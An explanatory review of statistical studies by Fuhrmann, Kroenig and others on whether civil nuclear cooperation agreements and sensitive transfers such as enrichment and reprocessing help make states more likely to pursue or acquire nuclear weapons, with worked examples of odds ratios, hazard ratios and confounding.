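# Do civil nuclear cooperation agreements cause proliferation? The statistical evidence

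## What the studies ask, and the terms and statistics they use

Civil nuclear cooperation is the supply of nuclear technology, material or training by one state to another for peaceful use. Examples include research reactors, power stations, fuel and courses for engineers. Since the 1950s it has usually run under a cooperation agreement, which is a treaty or contract between the two governments. Much of what a country needs for a nuclear power industry is also necessary for a bomb. Since 2009, political scientists have used data on nearly every country to test whether peaceful help made states more likely to seek nuclear weapons or to succeed in building them, and they disagree. Fuhrmann (2009), in *Spreading Temptation*, concluded that even training scientists raises the likelihood of both, while Miller (2017), in *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation*, found that states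 with nuclear energy programmes were not significantly more likely to pursue weapons.

Nephew (2020) recounts in *Reconsidering US Nuclear Cooperation Agreements* that the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 banned transfers of nuclear material, equipment and technology to other countries, and that the United States limited access even for Britain, a partner in the wartime bomb project. By 1953 the Soviet Union and Britain had nuclear weapons despite these restrictions. That December President Eisenhower reversed course in his "Atoms for Peace" speech to the United Nations, proposing an international agency that would hold a stockpile of nuclear material and put atomic energy to use in farming, medicine and electricity supply. Congress rewrote the Act in 1954 to permit exports to countries that promised not to use them to make weapons. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) was founded in 1957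 to spread peaceful nuclear technology and to apply safeguards, the inspections and accounting meant to detect diversion to weapons. Research reactors soon multiplied around the world.

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which opened for signature in 1968, turned this policy into a general exchange. States without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and accept IAEA safeguards on their civil nuclear material. In return, Article IV recognises their right to peaceful nuclear technology. As Miller points out, that right can extend to the most sensitive plants as well as to reactors, so a government that wants weapons can acquire much of the necessary equipment while citing the treaty. If peaceful help leads to weapons programmes, the exchange partly defeats its own purpose.

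### Two routes to fissile material

A nuclear weapon needs either highly enriched uranium or plutonium. Natural uranium contains about 0.7 percent uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. Enrichment raises that share to between 3 and 5 percent for most power reactors and to around 90 percent for a typical weapon. The usual machine today is the gas centrifuge, a metal cylinder that spins at roughly the speed of sound. Operators can turn reactor fuel into weapons-grade uranium by reconnecting the centrifuges or feeding the product back through them, and making the reactor fuel already takes most of the separation work. An enrichment plant can therefore produce bomb material without a reactor. Building such a plant without help is difficult. Kroenig (2009), in *Importing the Bomb*, describes how Iraq tried centrifuges, chemical enrichment, ion exchange and lasers without success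 before it settled on electromagnetic separation.

Reactors produce plutonium whenever they run, because some of the uranium in their fuel absorbs neutrons. Reactors that use graphite or heavy water are best suited to weapons production, but Miller notes that ordinary light-water reactors, by far the most common kind, also make usable plutonium. This plutonium is mixed with uranium and intensely radioactive waste in the spent fuel, and nobody can make a weapon from it until a reprocessing plant separates it chemically. A state with a reactor but no reprocessing plant therefore has plutonium it can't use in a weapon, along with engineers who know a good deal about the fuel cycle (all the steps from mining uranium to handling spent fuel). For this reason, several of the studies separate out sensitive transfers, meaning help with enrichment plants, reprocessing plants or bomb design, or the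 supply of significant amounts of weapons-grade material.

### An agreement is not a delivery

Section 123 of the 1954 Act sets the requirements for American cooperation agreements. Nephew explains that the original version required an agreement to state the terms, duration, nature and scope of the cooperation. The partner also had to guarantee that it would maintain the agreed security safeguards, would use nothing it received for weapons or any other military purpose, and would not pass material on except as the agreement allowed. Congress added much stricter requirements in 1978, partly because India had exploded a nuclear device four years earlier. The partner now had to keep IAEA safeguards on all its nuclear material, whoever had supplied it. Washington gained the right to demand its exports back after a nuclear test or a breach of safeguards, and the partner needed American consent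 to enrich or reprocess material under the agreement. A typical American agreement from 1960 therefore differs considerably from one from 1990, but a simple count of agreements gives them the same weight.

Keeley (2024), in *A List of Bilateral Civilian Interstate Nuclear Cooperation Agreements*, warns that a signed agreement may have no activity under it, and that cooperation may go on without one. The list includes agreements on power and research reactors, fuel supply and fusion, but also on safety, regulation and emergencies, and some broad science treaties with a nuclear element. It leaves out most commercial contracts. The 2009 edition had 2,269 entries and the current one has 4,844, mostly because more sources became accessible. Keeley advises researchers to discard the older edition and update any results that rest on it. A count of agreements therefore measures diplomatic ties of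 very mixed content, and it need not have the same relationship to proliferation as a count of finished reactors, which measures hardware.

### Exploration, pursuit and acquisition

Researchers usually divide the path to a weapon into stages. During exploration, a government seriously considers building a weapon, for instance by authorising studies, but does not commit itself. During pursuit, it takes important steps toward a weapon, such as a cabinet decision or work on technology useful only for weapons. Kroenig defines acquisition as the point when a state first explodes a nuclear device or, if it does not test straight away, first assembles a deliverable weapon.

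Researchers commonly use three codings, or lists of dates. Singh and Way (2004), in *The Correlates of Nuclear Proliferation*, introduced the three-stage version, and Way has since updated the dates. Jo and Gartzke (2006), in *Codebook and Data Notes for "Determinants of Nuclear Weapons Proliferation"*, recognise only two stages, having a weapons programme and having weapons. Bleek (2017), in *When Did (and Didn't) States Proliferate?*, re-examined the history, documenting each date and flagging plausible alternatives. The paper counts thirty-one countries that have at least explored the nuclear weapons option since the late 1930s and ten that acquired deliverable weapons. Two published summaries of the paper differ on whether sixteen or seventeen countries launched programmes.

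The first two lists differ on some important countries, as these selected dates show. The dates on the left are the updated ones that *Making it Personal* (Way and Weeks 2012) reproduces.

| Country | Pursuit, updated dates in Way and Weeks | Weapons programme, Jo and Gartzke |
|---|---|---|
| Australia | 1961–1973 | none |
| Egypt | 1965–1974 | none |
| Iran | from 1985 | 1974–1978, and from 1984 |
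| Iraq | 1982–1995 | 1973–2002 |
| Libya | 1970–2003 | none |
| South Africa | from 1974 | from 1971 |
| Sweden | explored only | 1946–1969 |

Some of these gaps come from different thresholds and others from different kinds of evidence. Jo and Gartzke date a programme from the year the country's highest decision maker authorised it. For states outside the five recognised as nuclear powers under the NPT, that decision is usually secret, so they use the year in which nuclear activity noticeably increased. They count buying or building reactors, apart from small research reactors, as nuclear activity. They therefore date Iran's programme from 1974, when the country set up its atomic energy organisation and obtained a ten-year fuel contract with the United States, and Iraq's from 1973, when it was negotiating to buy reactors from France.

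When researchers treat a civil nuclear deal as part of the evidence for a weapons programme, the two will be correlated in the data whether or not one caused the other.

### The research that came before

Two regression studies set the pattern for later work. A regression estimates how an outcome varies with one factor while holding other measured factors fixed. One of the studies, by Singh and Way, found proliferation strongly associated with economic development, an external threat, the lack of a great-power security guarantee, and weak integration into the world economy. One of its measures of industrial capacity is a yes-or-no variable for whether a country both makes its own steel and can generate more than 5,000 megawatts of electricity. Countries that met both conditions faced a greater risk of becoming nuclear powers.

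Jo and Gartzke (2007) used a finer scale, which gives a country one point for each of seven things: uranium deposits, metallurgists, chemical engineers, nuclear engineers, specialists in electronics and explosives, nitric acid production, and electricity production. The indicators are rough. For example, Jo and Gartzke infer metallurgical skill from the production of crude steel or aluminium, and chemical skill from the production of nitric or sulphuric acid. Still, like the earlier study, theirs found that countries with more of this latent capacity were more likely to seek or acquire weapons.

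Neither study examined where the capacity came from. A country whose nuclear engineers trained abroad gets the same point as one that trained its own. Kroenig made this gap the starting point for work on foreign help.

### Reading the numbers

Most of these studies count country-years. A country-year is one country observed for one year, so 100 countries over 60 years make 6,000. The invented figures below cover 6,000 country-years, including 15 in which a state begins to pursue a weapon. They are grouped by whether the state had received foreign nuclear help and whether it had a hostile neighbour.

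| Invented country-years | Number | Starts of pursuit | Yearly rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile neighbour, help | 800 | 8 | 1.0% |
| Hostile neighbour, no help | 200 | 2 | 1.0% |
| No hostile neighbour, help | 1,000 | 1 | 0.1% |
| No hostile neighbour, no help | 4,000 | 4 | 0.1% |
| All with help | 1,800 | 9 | 0.5% |
| All without help | 4,200 | 6 | 0.14% |

In the last two rows, the odds of a start are 9 to 1,791 among country-years with help and 6 to 4,194 among those without. Dividing the first odds by the second gives an odds ratio of about 3.5. An odds ratio of 1 would mean the odds were the same with and without help.

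A hazard ratio is similar to an odds ratio but takes account of time. The hazard is the risk that an event happens now, given that it has not happened yet. For each date on which a state acquired a weapon, the Cox model, which Kroenig and others use, compares that state with all those that still had none. If the yearly rates in the invented table stayed constant, the hazard ratio would also be about 3.5, since odds ratios and hazard ratios are nearly equal when events are rare. Studies often report the ratio as a percentage increase, so 3.5 becomes a rise of 250 percent.

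The ratio between two risks can be large even when both risks are small. At the invented rates, a state with help has about a 9.5 percent chance of starting a weapons effort over twenty years, compared with 2.8 percent for a state without it.

In the first four rows, the yearly rate is 1 percent for states with a hostile neighbour and 0.1 percent for the others, whether or not they received help. Help therefore makes no difference in this invented world. The ratio of 3.5 arises because threatened states receive more help and also want weapons more. The hostile neighbour is a confounder, a factor that affects both who gets help and who seeks the bomb. The wider problem is a selection effect, which means that recipients already differed from other states before the help arrived. A regression can correct for hostile neighbours, because researchers can observe them, but not for a leader's private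 decision to build a bomb, which may be why the country sought reactors.

Controlling for a post-treatment variable, meaning one that foreign help itself changes, can bias the estimate of the help's effect. Suppose foreign help trains nuclear engineers, and the engineers make a weapons programme feasible. Comparing only countries with equal numbers of engineers would then leave out the effect that help has through training them. Way and Weeks borrow a parallel from labour economics: a researcher who wants the full effect of education on earnings should not hold occupation fixed, because education helps determine occupation. They add that the resulting error can exaggerate an effect as well as hide it. Jo and Gartzke's seven-point scale raises this problem for studies of foreign help, because a country gets one point for having nuclear engineers, and a foreign-built power station may help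 it get another.

All of these methods rely on very few events. Between 1945 and 2000 nine states acquired nuclear weapons: the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France, China, Israel, India, South Africa and Pakistan. North Korea became the tenth in 2006. Pursuit is more common, but the updated dates in Way and Weeks still show only eighteen states pursuing nuclear weapons at any time since 1945. Kroenig's main models cover 156 countries and 5,901 country-years, with at most nine acquisitions among them. In one of those models, states above the steel-and-electricity threshold have a hazard about 31 times that of otherwise similar states below it. That estimate is large but not precise, because with so few events a handful of cases can change it a lot. In the invented table, for example, shifting just two of the fifteen starts from the states with help to those without would cut the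 ratio from 3.5 to about 2.

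## Do countries with more cooperation agreements seek and build weapons more often?

Fuhrmann's *Spreading Temptation* is the main statistical case that ordinary civil nuclear help spreads weapons. Fuhrmann compared more than 2,000 bilateral cooperation agreements signed between 1950 and 2000 with countries' records of seeking and acquiring nuclear weapons. Countries that received civil help were more likely to start a weapons programme and to acquire a bomb, especially if they also faced security threats. Fuhrmann concluded that the major suppliers, including the United States, should reconsider helping other countries develop civil nuclear programmes.

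Within a year, Bluth, Kroenig, Lee and Sailor criticized the article and debated it with Fuhrmann in the journal that had published it (*Correspondence*, 2010). Fuhrmann's later book, *Atomic Assistance* (2012), devotes one half to why states share nuclear technology and the other to how that sharing affects the spread of nuclear weapons.

### Cheaper programmes and later crises

The argument is that civil nuclear help makes a weapons programme easier and less likely to fail, even if nobody in the government has weapons in mind when it accepts the help. Before it can start on a bomb, a government with no nuclear experience must train physicists and engineers, learn to handle radioactive material and build laboratories. This takes years and may fail. Civil help, given for purposes such as electricity or medical research, provides much of this groundwork.

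In Fuhrmann's account, governments want a bomb because their security is threatened, not because a bomb has become easier to build. A government that faces such a threat after years of civil help already has people and equipment it can use, while one without help faces a slow project that may fail. Fuhrmann concludes in the book that the danger is greatest when a country goes through an international crisis after receiving help.

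That order weakens the objection that countries sign agreements because they already want weapons. If nobody foresaw the crisis when the agreement was signed, it can't have been the motive for signing. The objection is stronger where a rivalry is old. India and Pakistan, Fuhrmann's two case studies, fought their first war in 1947, before the era of civil nuclear agreements, so each could expect further conflict when it signed.

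Starting a weapons programme and finishing one also test different parts of the argument. Civil help can encourage leaders to start if they believe, even wrongly, that it has put a bomb within reach, but it can help them finish only if it was useful. Because no country acquires a home-made bomb without first trying to build one, anything that makes starting more likely will tend to be associated with acquisition too in a model that compares countries that acquired weapons with all others. To learn whether help makes programmes succeed, a researcher would have to compare countries that already had programmes, and there have been fewer than twenty, according to the Way and Weeks dates.

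### What "especially under threat" could mean

Researchers usually test a claim like Fuhrmann's about crises with an interaction term, which lets the effect of one factor depend on another. In a simple version, H is 1 for a country that has received help and 0 otherwise, and C is 1 for a country that has been through a crisis:

log-odds of starting a programme = a + bH + cC + d(H × C)

The effect of help is b in quiet times and b + d in a crisis. If d is zero, help multiplies the odds by the same factor in both. The invented yearly risks below show two hypothetical cases where it would be true to say that help is dangerous, especially under threat.

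| Invented situation | Help triples the risk everywhere | Help matters only in a crisis |
|---|---|---|
| No help, no crisis | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Help, no crisis | 0.3% | 0.1% |
| Crisis, no help | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Help and crisis | 1.5% | 1.5% |

Even though d is zero in the first case, help adds one percentage point to the yearly risk in a crisis and only 0.2 points in quiet times, because the risk was already higher in a crisis. In the second case, b is zero and the whole effect of help comes from d.

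Fuhrmann's theory, read strictly, predicts something close to the second world, since a weapons programme requires both a low cost and a motive. The broader claim that peaceful help raises the risk of proliferation fits the first better. In the second world, a supplier could sell safely to any country that will stay out of serious crises. But it must decide before any crisis comes, and it can't take back what the buyer's engineers have learned.

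Telling the two worlds apart takes a lot of data, but only eighteen states have pursued nuclear weapons. An even split across the four rows would put four or five states in each, and in practice some rows will hold fewer. It is therefore easier to establish the general pattern, that threatened countries with help are the most likely to start programmes, than the exact shape of the interaction.

### What the agreements data record

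Fuhrmann's public dataset contains more than 1,500 treaties signed from 1945 to 2003, according to *nca_df*, a guide to the dataset for users of statistical software. The dataset draws on the 2003 version of a list of agreements that James Keeley began compiling in the 1980s, and the guide cites the 2012 book as its reference. The article had more than 2,000 agreements from a shorter period, 1950 to 2000, so Fuhrmann presumably counted differently in the two works. Anyone who re-runs the article's tests on the public dataset may be testing a somewhat different measure.

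The file's seven columns give each country's name and code number, the year, a marker that an agreement exists, and its type. No column shows which country was the supplier, how much the deal was worth, when it expired or whether anything arrived. There are 3,152 rows, about two for each treaty, which suggests that every treaty appears once for each party. If so, simply adding up a country's rows would count the United States as receiving help whenever it gave some, and a researcher would need other evidence to tell which way the help flowed.

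The ten American agreements that the guide prints as a sample show how uneven the entries are:

| Partner of the United States | Year and type |
|---|---|
| Canada | 1955, power; 1969, 1987 (two) and 1988, "intangibles" |
| Cuba | 1956, research |
| Dominican Republic | 1956, research |
| Mexico | 1965, safety; 1969, "intangibles"; 1980, safety |

"Intangibles" presumably means training and the exchange of information. Measured by the number of agreements, Canada got five times as much from the United States as Cuba did. But by 1987 Canada had a mature nuclear industry and was exporting its own reactors, so the later agreements can hardly have changed what it could build. A first research agreement might matter far more to a country with no nuclear scientists.

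The gaps in the underlying list are not random either. Keeley at first worked from printed material and had systematic access only to the United Nations, American and Canadian treaty series and, to some degree, British government papers. Keeley compares the rest of the search to "opportunistic looting" and warns of clear gaps in Russian, Eastern European, Chinese and Arab sources. The early versions also left out several American grants for reactors and related equipment, which were among the most tangible forms of help in the Atoms for Peace years. Keeley added these grants in 2009, too late for the version Fuhrmann used.

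Random mistakes in a count usually pull its estimated effect toward zero, so they would probably make Fuhrmann's estimate too low. Mistakes that follow a pattern can bias it in either direction. Libya and Iraq both received Soviet nuclear help, and if the list misses Soviet deals with countries like these, the true link between help and weapons programmes is stronger than the estimate. But Keeley also relied on secondary sources, and people who write about proliferation look hardest at suspect countries. A minor Iraqi deal may have been more likely to be published than a minor Portuguese one, which would exaggerate the link. Nobody can tell from the list alone which error is larger.

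Renewals also complicate the count. The American nuclear regulator often signed five-year safety agreements and then extended them, sometimes with changes. If a researcher counts each renewal, a country that has exchanged safety information with the United States for thirty years appears to have received a great deal of help. Keeley now treats most series of renewals as single entries, but admits that the wording often leaves it unclear whether a new text renews the old one or replaces it, and that the two governments may disagree.

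Some early entries are not clearly civil. Keeley notes that agreements up to the end of the 1950s often mixed civil and military purposes, and gives as examples some Soviet agreements with China and Soviet deals with allies on prospecting for minerals. China tested a bomb in 1964. If a count of peaceful agreements includes help that was partly meant for weapons, it will predict weapons, but this is little evidence of what happens when a supplier sells a research reactor to a country with no plans for weapons. Researchers could check how much this matters by dropping the agreements signed before 1960, though they would lose some of the few acquisitions they have.

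Dates also matter, because Fuhrmann's theory depends on help coming before the crisis and the crisis before the programme. Keeley uses the date an agreement took effect or, if that is unavailable, the date it was signed. If neither is available, he uses the date a source reported the deal, which may be later than the deal itself. Many end dates are unknown, so researchers often cannot tell which agreements were in force in a given year. A running total of all the agreements a country has signed avoids that problem, but it never falls, so it will be high for any country with a long nuclear history, including one whose cooperation stopped decades ago.

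Signing an agreement is also very common. Keeley's current list covers 146 parties, all but two of them states. Even if all eighteen states that pursued weapons are on it, they make up only about one signatory in eight. Having an agreement is therefore weak evidence that a country will seek weapons, and Fuhrmann's case has to rest on how much help countries received and what happened to them afterwards. Fuhrmann finds in separate work that the amount of help depends on political relationships, with suppliers favouring their allies and the enemies of their enemies, and democracies favouring each other.

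### Is any kind of help harmless?

The boldest claim in the 2009 article is that every form of peaceful nuclear help, from training courses to power reactors, carries some risk of proliferation. If that is right, suppliers can't eliminate the risk by choosing safer equipment, because some of it comes from what people learn.

The types of agreement are hard to separate in the data. A country that buys a power reactor usually gets training with it, and may already have had a research reactor for years. Suppose a country signs a training agreement in 1958, a research agreement in 1962 and a power agreement in 1970, and starts a weapons programme in 1975. Each type will then predict the programme when a researcher tests it alone, even if only one of them made any difference. Putting all the types into one model would help if enough countries had received one kind of assistance without the others,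 but with so few weapons programmes, the estimates would be fragile.

The labels also don't show exactly what each deal included, since many agreements are general and cover research, training and supply together. Keeley, who sorts the list into different kinds of categories from Fuhrmann's, calls the classification "preliminary" and "rough-and-ready" and urges researchers to read the entries themselves.

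Safety agreements can help test whether nuclear assistance itself leads to weapons programmes, because a country should learn very little about bombs from an agreement on inspecting reactors or responding to accidents. If safety agreements predicted weapons programmes about as well as research agreements did, the likely explanation would be that both reflect a country's general interest in nuclear technology. If only research and power agreements predicted them, Fuhrmann's explanation would be much more plausible. Researchers can run this comparison because the public dataset labels safety agreements separately. The result would not be conclusive, since countries tend to sign safety agreements once they already have something to keep safe.

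The physical argument for Fuhrmann's broad claim is stronger for some kinds of help than for others. Henry Sokolski, in an endorsement of *Atomic Assistance*, points out that fresh reactor fuel can speed up the production of weapons uranium, even when the power plant is sold as proliferation-resistant. But a country needs an enrichment plant to turn that fuel into weapons material, and a reprocessing plant to extract the reactor's plutonium. A power reactor is therefore much more useful for building a bomb if the country has, or can get, one of those plants.

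## Transfers of enrichment, reprocessing and weapon designs

Kroenig studied sensitive transfers, meaning help with enrichment, reprocessing or bomb design, or the supply of weapons-grade material. At any given time, states that had received such transfers were about eight times as likely to acquire nuclear weapons as otherwise similar states that had not. Kroenig concludes that researchers should pay less attention to which states want the bomb and more to which can build it. But only three recipients had acquired weapons by 2000, when the data end, and the finding depends heavily on how one interprets those cases.

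### Four ways a transfer can help

Working designs for enrichment plants and implosion weapons are secret. (An implosion weapon uses ordinary explosives to squeeze a core of uranium or plutonium until it sets off a runaway chain reaction.) A country that receives a proven design can copy it instead of inventing its own. Kroenig cites the view that Pakistan would have found it very hard to design its implosion weapon without Chinese blueprints.

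Much of the skill is tacit knowledge, which people learn through practice and can't easily write down, so drawings are not enough. New centrifuge operators often struggle to keep the spinning cylinders from going out of control and crashing. A supplier can send people who have already solved such problems. When China gave Pakistan enrichment technology in the early 1980s, Chinese technicians stayed until the plant was fully working.

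Help also saves money. Iraq spent billions of dollars on its weapons effort and never got a bomb, but suppliers of sensitive technology have often charged little or nothing for it. Between 1958 and 1960, for example, the Soviet Union "loaned" China key parts for an enrichment plant at Lanzhou and reprocessing plants at Jiuquan, partly because it feared an American attack on the Chinese mainland.

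Finally, such help shortens the time other governments have to intervene. Iraq was still far from a bomb when Israel destroyed its Osiraq reactor from the air in 1981. Israel's programme had moved much faster. In 1958 it had an atomic energy commission and a small research reactor. France then built a large plutonium-producing reactor and a reprocessing plant at Dimona, handed over a weapon design, trained Israeli scientists and let Israelis watch French nuclear tests. The United States opposed an Israeli bomb but had few ways left to stop the work by the time its intelligence agencies understood how far it had gone. Israel assembled its first weapon by 1967.

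The point about tacit knowledge can also count against Kroenig's argument. If know-how is hard to write down, it is hard to export, and a country may receive equipment that it can't run. The political scientist Alexander Montgomery has made this objection. According to the Wilson Center's profile of him, every later nuclear power took longer than the Manhattan Project, the American wartime programme, because nuclear ideas and equipment are difficult to move from one setting to another. China got a weapon six years after its first sensitive transfer, Israel after eight and Pakistan after sixteen. Even with generous help, these countries needed years of work, but we can't tell how much time the help saved because nobody knows how long each would have taken alone.

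### The coding rule and the twelve recipients

Kroenig counts a state as a recipient once another state has made a sensitive transfer to it. His guide to a significant amount of weapons-grade material is the IAEA's assumption that 8 kilograms of plutonium or 25 kilograms of weapons-grade uranium is enough for a basic device. Help with a plant can cover the whole plant or key parts, such as centrifuges or hot cells (shielded chambers for handling highly radioactive material). Scientific exchanges, uranium prospecting, fuel services, bombers, missiles and reactors of any kind don't count.

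Each case needed at least two sources. Kroenig started from a database kept by the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit group, and added histories of individual programmes. The resulting variable is 0 until the first sensitive transfer and 1 in every year after it. These are the twelve recipients between 1945 and 2000:

| Recipient | First help | Supplier | Kind of help | Weapon by 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
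| China | 1958 | Soviet Union | Reprocessing, enrichment | 1964 |
| Israel | 1959 | France | Reprocessing, weapon design | 1967 |
| Japan | 1971 | France | Reprocessing | No |
| Pakistan | 1974 | France, China | Reprocessing, enrichment, weapon design | 1990 |
| Taiwan | 1975 | France | Reprocessing | No |
| Iraq | 1976 | Italy | Reprocessing | No |
| Brazil | 1979 | Germany | Reprocessing, enrichment | No |
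| Egypt | 1980 | France | Reprocessing | No |
| Iran | 1984 | China, Pakistan | Reprocessing, enrichment | No |
| Algeria | 1986 | China | Reprocessing | No |
| Libya | 1997 | Pakistan | Reprocessing, enrichment, weapon design | No |
| North Korea | 1997 | Pakistan | Reprocessing, enrichment | No (tested in 2006) |

Many analysts suspect that Pakistan also gave Iran and North Korea a weapon design, but Kroenig found no firm evidence of it. In a companion article, *Exporting the Bomb* (2009), he argues that suppliers made these transfers for strategic reasons rather than for money.

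A yes-or-no variable treats very unequal packages of help as the same. Five of the twelve recipients (Japan, Taiwan, Iraq, Egypt and Algeria) received help only with reprocessing, and none of them has built a bomb. The other seven received at least two kinds of help, and three of them had weapons by 2000. A state may need more than one kind of help to build a bomb, or suppliers may have given more to states that were already more determined to build one. Twelve cases are too few to tell these explanations apart.

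### The raw count

Three of the twelve recipients (25 percent) had acquired weapons by 2000. So had six other countries: the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France, India and South Africa. The statistical models cover 156 countries, so if all twelve recipients are among them, the rate for the remaining 144 is about 4 percent. If the nine countries with weapons were a random draw from the 156, three or more would be recipients about 2 percent of the time, which makes chance an unlikely explanation. But two or more would be recipients about 14 percent of the time, so this conclusion depends on a single country.

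These totals don't account for how long recipients had to use what they received. Libya and North Korea, for example, had only four years in the data. Recipients account for about 197 country-years, counting each from its first help until it acquired a weapon or the data ended. Three acquisitions occurred in those years, a rate of 1.5 percent a year. Six occurred in the other 5,700 or so country-years, a rate of about 0.1 percent a year. The rate for recipients is roughly fourteen times as high.

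The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain all had the bomb before any country on the list had received help, so they are of little use in judging whether recipients were more likely than other states at the time to get the bomb. By 1964, when China tested its first weapon, only China and Israel had received help, and both got the bomb within a decade of their first help. Ten more countries received sensitive help from 1971 onward, and by 2000 only Pakistan had used it to build a weapon.

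Suppliers had become more careful in the meantime. *U.S. Nuclear Cooperation with India* (Kerr 2009) recounts that the United States responded to India's 1974 nuclear explosion by creating the Nuclear Suppliers Group, in which exporting countries agree on restrictions. The NPT had also come into force in 1970. A single estimate for the whole period combines years when a state could buy a reprocessing plant with little scrutiny and years when the same purchase would have alarmed other governments, so it may be a poor guide to the risk of a transfer today.

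### From coefficients to risks

Kroenig used Cox models to adjust for other differences between states. The fullest model holds fixed income per person, industrial capacity, long-running rivalries, alliances with nuclear powers, democracy, and trade and its growth. The coefficient for sensitive help is 2.093, with a standard error of 0.641. Raising the constant *e* (about 2.718) to the power of a Cox coefficient gives the hazard ratio:

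hazard ratio = e^2.093 ≈ 8.1

A ratio of 8.1 is a rise of 711 percent, the figure that Kroenig reports. To find the usual 95 percent interval, one adds and subtracts 1.96 standard errors before taking the exponential:

lower end = e^(2.093 − 1.96 × 0.641) ≈ 2.3

upper end = e^(2.093 + 1.96 × 0.641) ≈ 28

The data are thus compatible with sensitive help multiplying the risk by anywhere from about 2 to 28. Even this range is probably too narrow. Kroenig's standard errors account for the dependence between repeated observations of the same country, but that correction is reliable only with many countries in each group, and only three recipients ever acquired a weapon.

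The same arithmetic gives these results for Kroenig's other models:

| Comparison | Coefficient (standard error) | Hazard ratio | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| All states, no controls | 3.323 (0.951) | 28 | 4.3 to 179 |
| All states, all controls | 2.093 (0.641) | 8.1 | 2.3 to 28 |
| All states, only the significant controls | 2.024 (0.786) | 7.6 | 1.6 to 35 |
| States with a weapons programme | 1.478 (0.694) | 4.4 | 1.1 to 17 |
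| Matched sample | 2.552 (1.029) | 13 | 1.7 to 96 |

The ratio is 28 without controls and about 8 with them, so much of the simple association comes from measured differences between recipients and other states. Every estimate is above 1, and so is the lower end of every interval.

The model of states with weapons programmes is the most useful for judging whether help makes a programme succeed. It compares only states that Jo and Gartzke list as having a programme, which leaves 18 countries and 398 country-years. Among these states, sensitive help is associated with a 338 percent higher risk of acquiring nuclear weapons. A simple difference between wanting a bomb and not wanting one can't explain this result, because every government was, according to that list, already trying to build one. But governments may have differed in how hard they were trying, and the most determined may also have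 worked hardest to find a supplier.

The sample also depends on a disputed list of states with weapons programmes. Jo and Gartzke record no programme for Egypt or Libya, but Way and Weeks, using updated dates, record both as pursuing weapons. Kroenig counts both as recipients of sensitive help, and neither built a bomb. Leaving them out excludes two recipients that failed, which may make the help look more effective than it was.

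### The matched sample

Kroenig also used matching, a method that pairs each country-year with help to the most similar country-year without it. Before matching, recipients were above the steel-and-electricity threshold in about 75 percent of their country-years, compared with 23 percent for other states, and were in a long-running rivalry in 76 percent, compared with 27 percent. One would expect states in these circumstances to seek a bomb, and to be able to build one, with or without a foreign supplier.

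Matching removed most of these gaps. Among the matched country-years without help, 73 percent were above the industrial threshold and 74 percent involved a rivalry. The two groups had been nearly equal in their share of alliances with nuclear powers, but matching made them somewhat less alike, at 45 percent with help and 53 percent without. The matched sample had 280 observations from 48 countries, and its coefficient of 2.552 implies a rise in risk of about 1,183 percent, which the article rounds to "more than 1,200".

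The interval after matching runs from 1.7 to 96 and contains the whole of the earlier one, so the data can't really support Kroenig's suggestion that the original models may, if anything, have underestimated the effect. Kroenig treats matching only as an extra check, because methodologists disagree about how to use it on data that follow countries through time. Matching also can't correct for the possibility that France helped Israel because Israeli leaders had already decided to build a bomb.

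### A result that rests on three countries

Kroenig got similar results when he used different acquisition dates, when he left out one control at a time in dozens of models, and when he tested other outcomes, such as exploration and pursuit of nuclear weapons. The finding also held when he removed China, Israel and Pakistan one at a time.

According to an endnote, sensitive help was no longer statistically significant when Kroenig deleted any two of the three countries. He calls this unsurprising, since only one recipient that acquired a weapon then remains. His explanation is reasonable, and the test does not prove that help has no effect, because a single success is too little to establish an effect even if a real one exists. But it also means that the evidence rests, in practice, on the histories of three countries, and the 5,901 country-years add much less information than their number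 suggests. If, say, China and Pakistan would have built weapons at about the same time without help, the statistical case would be very weak.

Extending the data to 2006 would add North Korea as a fourth success, but it is doubtful that this case supports the theory. North Korea's first test used plutonium from its own reactor, and it could already separate plutonium before 1997, when Kroenig dates the first Pakistani help. In a statistical model, the case would still count as support, because the data would show only that the help came before the bomb.

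The small number of cases also weakens Kroenig's broader conclusion that ability explains proliferation better than desire. Kroenig calls the support for explanations based on motive modest, because security and domestic politics appear to play some role but a state's ties to the world economy do not. In the model with all the controls, however, the coefficient for a long-running rivalry is 2.382, which implies a hazard ratio of about 11, higher than the ratio for sensitive help. The interval for the rivalry ratio runs from about 0.7 to 158, which is too wide to establish that supply matters more than motive.

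### Egypt, India and other hard cases

Kroenig's table lists Egypt as a recipient of French reprocessing help from 1980. But in the text of the same article, Kroenig describes Egypt as a state that wanted the bomb for decades, asked the Soviet Union and China for sensitive help, was refused by both and never built one. Kroenig also describes Iraq and Taiwan as states that received little sensitive help, though both are in the table.

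The two descriptions are compatible if Egypt received something, such as a few hot cells, that met the definition but was too small to matter. But in the statistics Egypt counts as a recipient that failed, while in the narrative it counts as a state that failed for lack of help, which supports the theory. The narrative is weaker evidence because it is easy to call help "substantial" after learning that the recipient succeeded. A reader who doubted the theory could just as well count Egypt, Iraq and Taiwan as failures of foreign help.

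The inconsistency probably doesn't inflate the statistical result, because Kroenig's table supports the theory less strongly than the text does. Moving Egypt to the other group would change the recipients' record from three in twelve to three in eleven, and moving Iraq and Taiwan as well would make it three in nine.

India is missing from the table, although it used civil help from Canada and the United States to develop the device it exploded in 1974. Kroenig's rule excludes reactors, so India counts as a country that acquired the bomb without sensitive help. If India's foreign help were counted as sensitive, the raw count of countries that acquired the bomb would become four of thirteen recipients against five of the other 143 countries, and the association would be stronger. But this would also blur Kroenig's distinction by treating help that suppliers regarded as ordinary civil cooperation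 as sensitive. Kroenig admits that the line between sensitive and other help "is often fuzzy in practice" but defends it as the one most technical experts draw.

The rule also covers only help from governments, so it excludes theft. The Pakistani scientist A. Q. Khan ran a network that supplied Iran, Libya and North Korea. At a Wilson Center discussion of the book, Kroenig argued that these deals count because Khan acted with the Pakistani government's support. George Michael, reviewing the book for Strategic Studies Quarterly, notes that Khan had taken centrifuge technology from Europe and that Pakistan's own programme used parts from many sources. China gave Pakistan a lot of help, including a weapon design and 50 kilograms of weapons-grade uranium, enough for two basic devices by the IAEA's figure. Even so, using this variable means attributing Pakistan's bomb to foreign governments when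 it also depended a good deal on stolen designs and private suppliers.

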